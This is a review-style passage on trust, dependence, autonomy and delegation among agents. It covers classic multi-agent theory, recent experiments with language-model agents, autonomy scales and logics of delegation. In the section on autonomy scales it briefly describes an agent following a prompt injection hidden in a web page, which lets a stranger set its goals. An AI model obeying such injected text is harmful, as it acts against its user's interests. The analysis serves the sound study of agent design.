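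An agent can score up to 6 points: one for each of the four blocks, one for the stack, and one for completing everything. In the first experiment, agents could use their dependences as often as they liked and asked the most trusted partner first. In the second, they could use dependence only once. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs, and the two middle columns are from the first experiment.

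| Trust threshold | Score, free use | Share of tasks delegated | Success rate of delegated tasks | Score, single use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 32% | 53% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 18% | 68% | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 6% | 76% | 1.25 |

The least demanding agents did best in the first experiment, although almost half of the tasks they delegated failed. When a task failed, they lost only time and could try again. They also asked the best available partner first, so their low threshold only gave them more agents to ask if that partner refused. Demanding agents often had no partner they were willing to ask.

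With a limit of one use, the order reversed, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores was only about 3%. Falcone and Sapienza had also made agents pick at random among the partners above their threshold. An undemanding agent could therefore no longer start with the best partner, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the limit and how much from the random choice. In a third experiment, they kept both changes and gave three agents a competence of 0.4 and three a competence of 0.9. The two thresholds nearly tied, with scores of 1.55 for 0.25 and 1.57 for 0.75.

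The first result applies to a small world in which partners are scarce and mistakes cost nothing. *Exploring the Dynamics of Learned, Pre-existing, and Partial Knowledge in Dependence Networks* (Sapienza and Falcone, 2024) changes both conditions. Its simulations use 30 agents, which each start with 10 units of money and pay to delegate. Agents with a trust threshold of 0.25 still achieved more goals than those with a threshold of 0.75 (3.41 against 2.31), but they finished with much less money (7.63 against 13.17). Sapienza and Falcone add goals and money together, counting each goal as one unit of money, which puts the higher-threshold agents ahead by 15.48 to 11.04. If a goal were worth more than about five units, the lower-threshold agents would score higher. How much trust to demand therefore depends on what failure costs relative to the value of the goal, and the simulations don't support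 a general rule.

### Do language-model agents act on their trust?

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026), Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can work out whom to trust, and whether this helps them. Five agents negotiate over a project with five open issues, such as its budget and location. A deal needs four of the five votes. One agent pretends to bargain in good faith but secretly wants no deal. The same agents play twenty games in a row, carrying over only a private trust score for each of the others. In one version, each agent counts the others' good and bad behaviour, and a formula much like Falcone and Sapienza's turns the counts into scores. In the other two, the model works out the scores itself, one with a fixed list of criteria and one without.

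The agents were good at spotting the blocker. By the fifth game in the main setting, they ranked it below everyone else in at least 82.5% of their assessments. But agents given only trust scores did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without them. The clearest results come from Grok-4.1-Fast, in games with one honest agent that holds out for more than its minimum. Without trust scores, 45.5% of these games ended in a deal. With scores alone, 35.5% to 45% did, depending on how the agents formed the scores. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the scores in proposals and votes, the rate rose to between 58% and 68.5%.

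Most of the gain from the instructions came from how agents used their trust scores, not from better scores. When Sarker and colleagues took scores that agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions, agreement was still between 61.5% and 66%. The scores mattered too. When every score was fixed at 0.5 or drawn at random, the same instructions brought no significant gain. The benefit also varied between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash often identified the blocker more accurately than Grok did, but its agreement rate rose by at most 16 points.

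Many failed games came very close to a deal. An honest agent proposed something every honest agent could accept, but one of them joined the blocker in voting against it, hoping for better terms. That agent usually knew who the blocker was but almost never noticed that its own vote had become decisive. In terms of the theory, these agents had worked out whom to trust but not who depended on whom. If a deal needs four of five votes and one voter is sure to refuse, the other four all depend on one another.

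Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because the others left little to measure. Some already agreed in more than 94% of games without trust scores, and others often accepted deals below their own minimum. So the experiment shows that models can fail to use accurate trust, but not how common this is among newer models. Recognising who is reliable seems fairly easy. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a harder set, though, small models managed only 40% to 52.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

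### When agents stop checking each other

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how agents behave in a game. Four agents each know the answer to one puzzle, and the team escapes if one of them volunteers the full password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. One teammate follows a script, so Chen controls how reliable it is. Chen compares each model with a version that has no memory of earlier games to separate trust from general caution.

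Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when their teammate was always right. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7. Despite all this checking, its agents survived only 44% of the games in which the teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of their deaths happened because nobody had volunteered.

A single failure in the first game made GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro direct more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread theirs over the whole team. After a teammate's two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 24% when the two failures were further apart. The formula in the 2023 simulation would treat both cases alike, because it only counts successes and failures.

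Chen ran each condition only five to ten times, with simple arithmetic puzzles, so the differences between models are tentative. The game also measures reliance more directly than trust. An agent might skip a check because it trusts its teammate or because it thinks the check isn't worth a coin. Chen's comparison with the memoryless version removes much of this ambiguity, since a check costs the same in both.

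*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) examines whether checking a partner is worthwhile. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or replace it. Each scenario includes all the probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol got all three decisions right in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

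A common mistake was buying tests that cost more than they were expected to save. In one scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. Models also reacted to evidence in the right direction but too strongly. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

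Some models also overlooked what they could learn by relying on a partner. In one scenario, two advisers each recommend a route. Booking both routes has a slightly lower expected cost at the first step than following one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but if the trip succeeds, the agent learns only that at least one route worked. Following one adviser reveals whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions and lowers the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. In 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower first-step cost 14 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

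In a smaller set of scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models exact probabilities for each partner's reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. As in the negotiation games, accurate beliefs about a partner were not enough for good decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a language model can make these decisions well when it knows the odds and the costs, but in an open system an agent would have to estimate both.

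## Can an agent depend on others and still be autonomous?

An agent can depend on another for one goal and still be autonomous from it for others. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) treats autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone, for a particular goal and in a particular context. For example, John is not autonomous from Carol when the e-mail server goes down, because he cannot restart it without her. But he is autonomous from her when he translates Greek, and she does not decide how he spends his day.

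An agent can also be autonomous from its environment. Rain wets a person's coat whatever she thinks, but she goes indoors only if she notices the rain, expects to get wet and would rather stay dry. Her behaviour depends on how she interprets the situation and on what she expects to happen.

### Self-sufficiency and freedom to decide

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, separate two meanings of the word. One is self-sufficiency, or not needing other agents' resources to reach a goal. This is what Sichman's agents mean when they classify themselves as "autonomous". The other is freedom to decide, which comes in three kinds:

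- **Executive autonomy:** the agent carries out a plan that someone else has fully specified, and decides nothing else.
- **Planning autonomy:** the agent receives a goal and chooses its own plan.
- **Goal autonomy:** the agent can have or find goals of its own.

A courier may be largely self-sufficient and still have very little freedom to decide. She owns her van, knows the town and uses none of the dispatcher's equipment. But the dispatcher sets the order of her stops and the streets she takes between them, so on this job she has only executive autonomy. Agent ag5 in Sichman's laboratory is in the opposite position, because it chooses its own goal and plan but can't typeset a page.

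So an agent can depend on others and still make its own decisions. But John's dependence on Carol can affect his decisions, because she can make her help conditional on how he does the rest of his work.

Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, restate finer distinctions that Castelfranchi drew later. An agent may depend on others for information, its interpretation, plans, goals, resources or permission, and with each kind of dependence it loses a matching kind of autonomy. Permission differs from the rest because an agent may have everything else it needs to act and still lack it. A junior doctor, for example, may have the skill, the instruments and a sound plan, but still have to wait for a consultant's signature. Schillo and Fischer add some kinds of autonomy that matter inside organisations, such as the freedom to leave and the freedom to speak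 for oneself. They conclude that no single number can measure how autonomous an agent is.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) argue in *Founding Autonomy* that joining a group can make an agent more autonomous in one respect and less in another. A surgeon who joins a hospital accepts its rota and procedures, but she gains the use of an operating theatre and can do operations that she could only have planned before.

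### How to influence an agent without taking it over

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, asks how an agent has to work inside if others are to influence it while it remains autonomous. The main conditions are these:

- The agent adopts another's goal only if it sees this as serving a goal of its own.
- Nobody can change its goals directly. Others can only affect its beliefs, and the agent may then revise its goals.
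- Nobody can change its beliefs directly either. The agent checks whether new information is relevant and credible before it accepts it.

Castelfranchi calls the result a "double filter" against influence. Suppose Carol asks John to translate her Greek text by Friday. John first has to believe that she needs it by then, and he might not if he knows her deadline is in March. He then has to see a reason to help, which he does because he needs the server. Carol's power over him works through his belief that he depends on her.

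Promises and threats can't change a belief, a principle Castelfranchi calls Pascal's law. Carol can pay John to *say* that the server is running, but not to believe it. Promises and threats do change what people do, because people form beliefs about what will happen if they refuse.

An agent can meet all these conditions and still be coerced. A shopkeeper who empties the till for an armed robber meets them, because she believes the threat on good evidence, cares more about her life than about the money, and adopts the robber's goal because it serves her own. The conditions rule out interference with how an agent makes its decisions, but the robber has interfered only with her options. Castelfranchi would probably accept this, since he also argues in the 1995 paper that dependence and power should limit an agent's autonomy.

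The first condition may sound like a demand for selfishness, but Castelfranchi rejects that reading. By the 2011 definition, x adopts the goal p from y when

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p))),

which means that x has the goal p because it believes that y has it, and only for as long as it believes this. The motive can vary. Adam Smith's butcher feeds his customers to earn a living. Partners in mutual dependence help each other because they want the same thing. More rarely, an agent helps with no further advantage in view, and here the goal of its own is simply that the other should get what it wants.

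Even if an altruistic motive counts, the condition still excludes Miceli and Cesta's benevolent agent, which needs no motive to adopt a goal. Because that agent adopts goals automatically, it has no motive for helping that it could weigh against other motives, whereas a nurse who stays late for a patient can weigh her reason for staying against her wish to get home to her children.

### Goals that come from motivations

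Castelfranchi's conditions concern what an agent does with other agents' goals. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) begins by tracing an agent's own goals to motivations, such as hunger, curiosity or greed. Greed can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, but it is not itself a goal because it does not describe a state of the world to bring about.

Luck and d'Inverno sort everything in the world by what it has. An object has capabilities, an agent also has goals, and an autonomous agent also has motivations. This makes "agent" a much wider term than elsewhere in the theory. For example, a cup that holds Anne's tea is her agent because it serves her goal. They call an agent with goals but no motivations a server agent.

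Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or may change. Hunger, for example, grows while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent also keeps a store of goals it knows about, and picks the set of goals that would do most for its motivations at that moment. It treats requests in the same way. It adopts a set of goals G from another agent only if

there is no other set H in its store with effect(H) > effect(G),

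where "effect" is the benefit to its motivations, given the goals it already has. So if Anne asks Bill to help her move a table, he agrees only if nothing else would suit him better. He may also change his mind later, for instance if Anne spoils some other arrangement of his. The cup has no choice about the tea.

Taken literally, Luck and d'Inverno's rule is stricter than Castelfranchi's. It requires that helping Anne be at least as good as anything else Bill could take on, not just that it serve one of his goals.

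Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, conclude that autonomy is all or nothing, since an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot. They contrast this "strong" view with the "weak" view, common in practical work, which equates autonomy with independence and so allows degrees. On the strong view, depending on others doesn't reduce an agent's autonomy. An autonomous agent can even generate the goal of submitting to someone else's authority, as people do when they follow an expert's instructions in a field they know little about.

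### The willing servant

Both accounts can count a butler as autonomous even if he gladly does whatever his employer asks. He may depend on the employer for his home and income, and he has no planning autonomy if the employer specifies every detail. But he adopts the employer's goals for a reason of his own, such as wages, affection or pride in the work, and his decision to serve came from his own motivations.

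The case is harder if a designer builds the servant with one fixed motivation, to do what its owner wants. By Luck and d'Inverno's definition this servant is autonomous, because it has a motivation. Yet it will never refuse an order, because no other action could serve its only motivation better. In practice it differs from the cup mainly in being able to work out for itself what its owner would like. Luck and colleagues partly anticipate this. They hold that, by definition, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but that a designer can guide it by choosing its motivations.

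Castelfranchi's condition on goals doesn't exclude the built servant either, because every order serves its one goal. But the conditions on beliefs distinguish a servant that checks what it is told from one that believes whatever it hears. Suppose a stranger at the door tells the servant that its owner wants the silver taken away. The first servant checks the story and keeps its autonomy from the stranger, while the second lets anyone who speaks to it decide what it does. Luck and d'Inverno's definition treats the two servants alike because it does not mention beliefs, and Castelfranchi's account is clearly better on this point.

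Neither account distinguishes the butler from the built servant that checks its facts, although most people would want to. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would make each stop serving. The butler would stop if he were no longer paid, if he came to dislike his employer, or if his employer asked him to help conceal a crime. The built servant would stop only if it learned that its owner wanted it to. By this test, autonomy is a matter of degree, because an agent can have more or fewer reasons to refuse.

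### Adjusting autonomy during the work

Under adjustable autonomy, how much an agent may decide can change during a job as the situation changes. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the delegatee (the agent that carries out the task) gains autonomy when the delegator specifies less of the task, gives up more of the checking, or leaves it more decisions. In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (2001), they also count whether the delegatee may reopen the negotiation as part of its autonomy.

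Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) point out in *Tuning the Collaboration Level with Autonomous Agents* that both the agent who delegates a task and the agent who performs it can widen or narrow the performer's autonomy. Suppose an editor lets a reporter decide how to handle a story. After two factual errors, the editor narrows her autonomy by asking to see her sources, but still lets her choose the structure. The reporter then finds that the story depends on a point of tax law and asks the editor to decide how to handle it, which narrows her own autonomy. She could also widen it by following a lead to another town without asking.

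The editor takes back the checking and leaves the structure alone because trust can differ from one part of a task to another. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that the delegator should decide what to hand over based on these differences. The editor could not work out which part to take back from a single overall trust score, like those in the simulations of the previous section.

Luck and colleagues describe a simpler measure, proposed by Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, which defines an agent's autonomy as its share in making a decision. An agent that decides alone has full autonomy, one that only follows commands has none, and one that decides jointly has less as more agents take part. This measure is easy to compute and adjust, but it is hard to know when to adjust it. A delegator that constantly checks on the delegatee saves little work by delegating. If the delegatee decides when to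 ask for help, it has to recognise the limits of its own competence, which is hardest when it knows least about the task.

### Scales of autonomy for AI agents

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

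| Level | Role of the user | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for preferences and expertise; the user can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for something risky |
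| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions; the user watches |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools at every level. At level 1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2 the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. At level 3 the agent draws up the whole research plan and revises it when the user objects. The example supports their main claim that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

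An earlier scale, published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, ties the two more closely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that its levels of autonomy correlate with levels of generality. The scales also use the word "consultant" differently. At level 2 of the 2023 scale, the AI is the consultant and acts only when someone calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' version the user is the consultant and the agent runs the work.

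*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It grades autonomy on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars, and treats it as one of four dimensions of an agent, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

Both accounts still treat autonomy as a relation. Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the request as the user, even if it is another AI agent. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, it becomes that agent's user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also allow the direction to come from another AI system.

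Feng and colleagues also separate self-sufficiency from freedom to decide, though in different terms. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little of what they call "agency", but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are less careful to separate the two. At their lowest level of autonomy, a system depends entirely on its principal (the person or system that directs it) for its ability to act, and can act only as the principal dictates. The courier with her own van and a fixed route meets the second condition but not the first.

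The first three of Feng and colleagues' levels preserve the difference between executive and planning autonomy, as planning moves from the user to the agent. Level 4 adds permission, since an agent may have the tools and the plan but still need approval to act. The scale does not cover goal autonomy. The user supplies the request at every level, so even a level 5 agent could be what Luck and d'Inverno call a server agent. Whether a language model has goals of its own is a separate question.

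The scale also leaves little room for adjustable autonomy. A user can pause a level 3 agent, and the agent can ask for help, but the developer chooses the level in advance. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers and agents know how an agent behaves. Such a certificate would work better for an agent that stays at one level than for one whose freedom changes during the job.

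The most serious loss is Castelfranchi's protection of beliefs and goals. Suppose a level 5 agent follows a prompt injection hidden in a web page. Its level stays the same because its user wasn't involved, but a stranger has given it a goal that it had no filter to block. The agent is autonomous from its user but not from the page's author, and a scale that measures only the user's involvement cannot show the difference.

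## What does it mean to delegate a task to another agent?

An agent delegates a task when it includes another agent's action in its own plan. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argue that accounts of both autonomy and cooperation need a theory of delegation. Suppose Marta, who works in Rome, has to give a talk in Lisbon. She needs a plane ticket, which she can buy herself or count on someone else to buy. If she counts on someone else, she has delegated the purchase, even if she never speaks to them.

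Marta delegates a task, meaning an action together with its result. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegating an action also means delegating at least one of its results, and that delegating a result also means delegating some action that will produce it, though the delegator may not know which one.

### From silent reliance to agreement

Suppose Marta's company has a travel office that books flights for every employee who is speaking at a conference. Marta sees her name on the list of speakers and does nothing about the ticket. This is weak delegation. Agent A weakly delegates a task to agent B when:

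- A wants the task done.
- A believes that B has the power to do it.
- A believes that B will do it in time and, if B can have intentions, that B intends to.
- A prefers to get it done through B.
- A has the goal of getting it done through B.
- A has the goal of not doing it itself.

The first four conditions make up A's trust in B, and the last two make up its decision to rely on B. "Prefers" is a technical term here, meaning that A believes it depends on B, either for the task or for some wider goal. For example, Marta could buy the ticket herself, but she would then have less time to prepare her talk.

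The travel office does not need to know that Marta is relying on it. Under these conditions, she can even delegate to something that has no beliefs, such as an alarm clock. The risk is that if the office doesn't know she is relying on it, it has no reason to warn her when it stops booking flights for speakers.

The belief that B *will* do the task is a demanding condition. Someone who turns to a colleague he hardly trusts, because nobody else is available, does not meet it. The degrees of trust that Falcone and Castelfranchi use in other work would describe his case better.

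Marta can also get a flight booked without asking. If her name is missing from the list, she can add it, knowing that the office will then book a flight as usual. *Delegation and mental states* (Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 2006) lists three forms of delegation in the 1998 theory: weak, mild and strict. Adding her name is mild delegation, because Marta induces the office to act but has no agreement with it.

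In strict delegation, Marta asks for the ticket and the office agrees to get it. Before they agree, she must want the ticket, believe that the office can get it, and prefer to get it that way. The office must believe that it can do the job. Afterwards, the two share mutual beliefs, which each side holds, believes the other holds, and so on. They believe that Marta expects the ticket in time and won't buy one herself. They also believe that the office knows she wants it, intends to get it, and has a social commitment to her, so it owes her the ticket.

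*A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics* (Doherty, Heintz and Landén, 2011) turns strict delegation into a procedure for unmanned aircraft that work with human operators in emergencies. An aircraft with a goal first checks whether it can reach the goal with its own abilities and resources. If it can't, it looks for an agent that it believes can do the task, and that agent must also believe it can. Operators and aircraft can delegate to each other. As described, the procedure has an aircraft ask for help only when it strongly depends on another agent, so it would not pass a search to a faster aircraft if it could manage the search alone.

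### One flight, six instructions

Delegation also varies in how much of the task the delegator specifies, who checks the result, and who decides when to act. Suppose Marta leaves the booking to an AI agent that can search the web and pay with her card.

| Marta's instruction | What the agent decides |
|---|---|
| "Buy seat 14C on Monday's 06:30 flight now. I'll check the confirmation." | Only how to carry out the steps, such as what to do if the payment page doesn't load |
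| "Buy me a flight that lands by ten on Monday, for under €200." | The airline, the flight and the seat |
| "Make sure I'm in Lisbon by ten on Monday." | All of that, and whether to fly on Sunday night or fly to Porto and take a train |
| "Buy a seat on the 06:30 flight if the fare drops below €120." | How to watch the fare, and whether it has dropped far enough |
| "Buy a seat on the 06:30 flight when the price is right." | What counts as a good price, and so when to buy |
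| "Buy a seat on the 06:30 flight and make sure the booking is valid. I won't look." | How to check the booking, and whether it is good enough |

The order for seat 14C is closed delegation, in which the delegator specifies the whole task. Delegation is open when the delegator gives only an abstract action, such as buying some flight or other, or only a result, such as being in Lisbon by ten. Most real instructions fall somewhere in between. The €200 limit shows one way to narrow an open task without supplying a plan. Doherty and colleagues make such limits a third part of the task, so that it becomes

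τ = (α, g, cons),

where α and g are the action and its result, as before, and cons is a set of constraints on matters such as time and resources.

When Marta gives an open instruction, the agent has to search for flights, compare them and choose one, as well as make the purchase. Falcone and Castelfranchi call searching, comparing and choosing meta-actions because they are about other actions. They say the agent has discretion over a task when the delegator leaves it some decision about the task.

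The delegator and the agent may disagree about how much an instruction leaves open. If Marta asks for "the usual flight", she may think she has specified everything, but an agent that has never booked for her has to guess what she means.

An agent has some say over timing even when Marta states an exact condition. A fare of €115 may not include a suitcase, so the agent has to work out whether the price has really dropped below €120. If she says "when the price is right", the agent has to set the condition as well as judge whether it has been met. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this as a form of initiative, because the agent acts on what it finds in its environment rather than on a new command. They also count unrequested help as initiative.

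Marta can check the result herself, leave the check to the agent, give it to a third party such as the travel office, or have no one do it, in which case she may not discover a mistake until she is at the airport. She may never say which she wants, because their roles or past dealings can settle it. The agent has more autonomy if it does the check or no one does. A check by the travel office saves Marta time but leaves the agent under as much control as if she had checked herself. An agent that checks its own work may also repeat its own mistake. If it misread the date of the talk and booked the wrong Monday, the confirmation will look correct to it.

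Marta could also have the agent draw up a plan for her to approve before it buys anything. *Delegating or Doing?* describes an earlier study of this arrangement, in which people gave a language-model agent everyday tasks such as booking flights and could inspect its actions and intervene. The task starts out open and becomes closed once the user approves the plan. Similarly, in Doherty and colleagues' procedure, an aircraft may replace the plan it receives with its own if the delegator agrees that the new plan is workable.

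Marta should decide how open an instruction to give based on what she trusts the agent to do. For a closed task, she only has to trust it to carry out the steps, but for an open one she has to trust it to find a good plan, choose well among alternatives and keep going when something goes wrong. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) also reports on earlier research into people's willingness to delegate to AI, which considered motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most strongly with what people wanted to delegate, and most preferred an AI that assists them to one that takes full control.

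### Why the delegatee has to decide something

Marta can't always avoid these risks by specifying the whole task, because when she writes her instruction she doesn't know which seats will be free or what they will cost when the agent reaches the payment page. If she asks for seat 14C and it has been taken, the agent has to come back and ask, and the next seat may be taken while she answers.

She could try to cover every case in advance: take 14D if 14C has gone, take the 08:00 flight if the 06:30 is full. But this only works for problems she can foresee, and writing the list soon takes longer than making the booking herself. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that open delegation is often necessary, not just convenient for people who lack skill or time, because part of the task requires local, up-to-date knowledge that the delegator doesn't have.

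They add that delegation to an autonomous agent is always open to some degree, because the agent has to monitor and adjust its actions as it carries them out. Even with the order for seat 14C, the agent has to deal with a page that won't load. This claim is much weaker than the one about local knowledge, because a delegator who knows the situation well can still leave the agent very little to decide.

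Agents are expected to be most useful where people strongly depend on them for knowledge, expertise, quick reactions or a physical skill, and less useful for boring jobs that people could do themselves. When delegators depend on an agent this strongly, they are also least able to write complete instructions. But an agent with more freedom to solve the problem is more likely to return a result the delegator did not expect.

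### A plan that nobody knows in full

Suppose Marta delegates her flight to one agent and her hotel to another, and prepares her talk herself. The flight agent may know nothing about the hotel or the talk, because she has delegated only part of her plan to it. She may not know how either agent does its task, because she has left both tasks open. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that Marta and the two agents can then carry out a plan that none of them knows in full, although each part is known to at least one of them.

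This makes the plan flexible, because the flight agent can switch airlines without involving anyone else, as long as Marta still arrives on time. But knowing every part does not guarantee that the parts fit together. Suppose the flight agent books a much cheaper seat on Sunday night, and the hotel agent has booked a room from Monday. Both have done what Marta asked, but she arrives in Lisbon with nowhere to sleep, and neither agent had the information to foresee the problem. She could have prevented this by telling each agent more about the rest of the plan, or by asking them to tell her about any change of date.

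### Three logics of delegation

Doherty and colleagues note that Falcone and Castelfranchi never gave terms such as "believes" and "has the goal" a formal semantics, which is a set of exact rules for when statements using those terms are true. Three later accounts of delegation use logics that have such rules. Two of these logics describe what agents believe and want, and the third describes what they are responsible for.

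Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, start from intention. On their account, an agent intends a result if it wants the result, does not believe that it already holds, and believes that the others will not bring it about without the agent's own intervention. So nobody can intend that the sun will rise. They then define two kinds of delegation. Agent i passively delegates the result φ to agent j when

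Prefᵢ F Stitⱼ φ and not Belᵢ φ and not Belᵢ not Stit₋ᵢ F Stitⱼ φ.

Pref stands for what an agent wants, Bel for what it believes, and F for "at some time in the future". Stitⱼ φ means that j sees to it that φ, and −i stands for everyone except i. The formula means that i wants j to bring about φ, does not believe that φ already holds, and thinks that j might bring it about no matter what i does now.

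In active delegation, i believes that j will *not* do so without i's intervention, and does not believe that φ will come about regardless of what j does. Lorini and colleagues prove that an agent intends the other agent to bring about φ when it delegates φ actively, but not when it delegates φ passively. Their example of passive delegation is Gabriela, who expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom. If she forces her flatmate to clean it, the delegation is active.

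For Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, delegation is something that an agent does by communicating. They object that Falcone and Castelfranchi leave this implicit. In their version based on a request, agent i delegates action α to agent j when:

- i wants j to do α and thinks it possible that j will.
- i does something, such as speaking, in order to communicate to j that i is relying on j and that j now has permission to do α.
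- i has the power to give that permission.
- j did not have permission before.

For example, a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car also permits the mechanic to work on it. When delegation is based on an order, the delegating agent i creates an obligation instead of a permission. An employee whom the company president sends to a press meeting, for instance, has no option to refuse.

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, start from responsibility. They write Tₓα when x is responsible for the doing of action α, whoever does it, and SₓA when x is responsible for achieving the result A. Delegation then puts one responsibility inside another:

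SₓT_yα → Tₓα.

If agent x is responsible for agent y's being responsible for α, x is also responsible for α. The rule comes from the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person. Delegation usually begins with a request or command, which creates a commitment for y. If y then does what it can to fulfil the commitment, x has met its own responsibility through y. Agent y may do this by delegating the task to a third agent, in which case the same steps repeat.

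Marta may not want that to happen if, for instance, she trusts only this agent with her card. Norman and Reed cannot simply forbid an action called "delegating", because there are many ways to delegate, including ordinary requests. They instead add a condition to the instruction:

T_yα and, for every other agent z, not S_yT_zα.

The agent must take responsibility for the booking and not make anyone else responsible for it. The agent has not broken this condition if the travel office books a flight on its own initiative.

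Norman and Reed also cover tasks given to groups. Suppose a manager tells Alice and John that at least one of them should prepare a presentation. If the instruction made only "Alice or John" responsible, and neither prepared it, the manager could not hold either person individually accountable. Norman and Reed therefore make each person responsible for ensuring that at least one of them does so. A more general version sets a minimum team size. If two of three people must attend a meeting and one falls ill, the other two can work out that they both have to go.

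### Where the accounts disagree

These differences affect which cases count as delegation. In every case in the table, Marta wants the ticket and does not buy it herself. Unless otherwise noted, the agent she asks had no permission to book before, and it agrees to do the job.

| Case | Falcone and Castelfranchi | Lorini and colleagues | Longin and Nguyen | Norman and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She silently counts on the travel office | Yes, weak | Yes, passive | No, only reliance | No |
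| She asks an agent, and it refuses | No | Yes, when she asks | Yes | No |
| She asks an agent that she doubts can do it | No | Yes, if she thinks it possible | Yes, if she thinks it possible | Yes |
| She asks an agent that already has permission to book | Yes | Yes | No, only a request | Yes |

The disagreement about silent reliance is partly about the word "delegation". Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, calls his concept of delegation more basic and broader than the one organisations use, in which the delegator also passes on powers, resources and duties. Tomašev and colleagues' framework for AI agents is closer to organisational usage, since it includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The broad concept is useful for explaining plans, because Marta's trip fails in the same way if the ticket never comes, whether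 or not she asked for it. But we can't use it to work out what the office owes her, because an agent that doesn't know it is being relied on has agreed to nothing.

Accounts also differ on whether a refused task was delegated, because some describe only the delegator. By Longin and Nguyen's formal definition, Marta has delegated the booking even if her message never arrives, because the definition requires only that she *intends* to inform the agent. For Lorini and colleagues, who require even less, Marta delegates actively once she is convinced that she has to do something to get the agent to book, even if she hasn't done it yet. Strict delegation is closer to ordinary usage here, since most people would say that a task the agent refused is still theirs to do.

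Norman and Reed seem right that an agent can delegate a task while doubting the other agent's competence. Their example is a teacher who gives students a task that the teacher doesn't believe they are competent to complete. The teacher may have good reasons, such as wanting to see how far they get, and it would be odd to deny that the students have received a task. Falcone and Castelfranchi's conditions suit a delegator who needs the result, as Marta does.

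Longin and Nguyen's condition about prior permission is the hardest to defend. They include it to distinguish delegation from an ordinary request. But under it, if Marta's first request gives the agent permission to book all her flights from then on, that request counts as delegation, while an identical one next month does not unless she makes it an order.

The logics also differ in what an agent can delegate. Lorini and colleagues define delegation only for results, and Longin and Nguyen formally define it only for named actions, so neither logic can express the difference between buying seat 14C by a fixed series of steps and getting Marta to Lisbon by any means that works. Norman and Reed can express both, and they criticise Castelfranchi and Falcone for always tying an action to a result. Castelfranchi and Falcone do let the delegator leave the action undefined, so the two accounts differ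 less than this criticism suggests. Of the two, however, only Norman and Reed's lets an agent delegate an action without any result.

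## How far may an agent depart from the task it was given?

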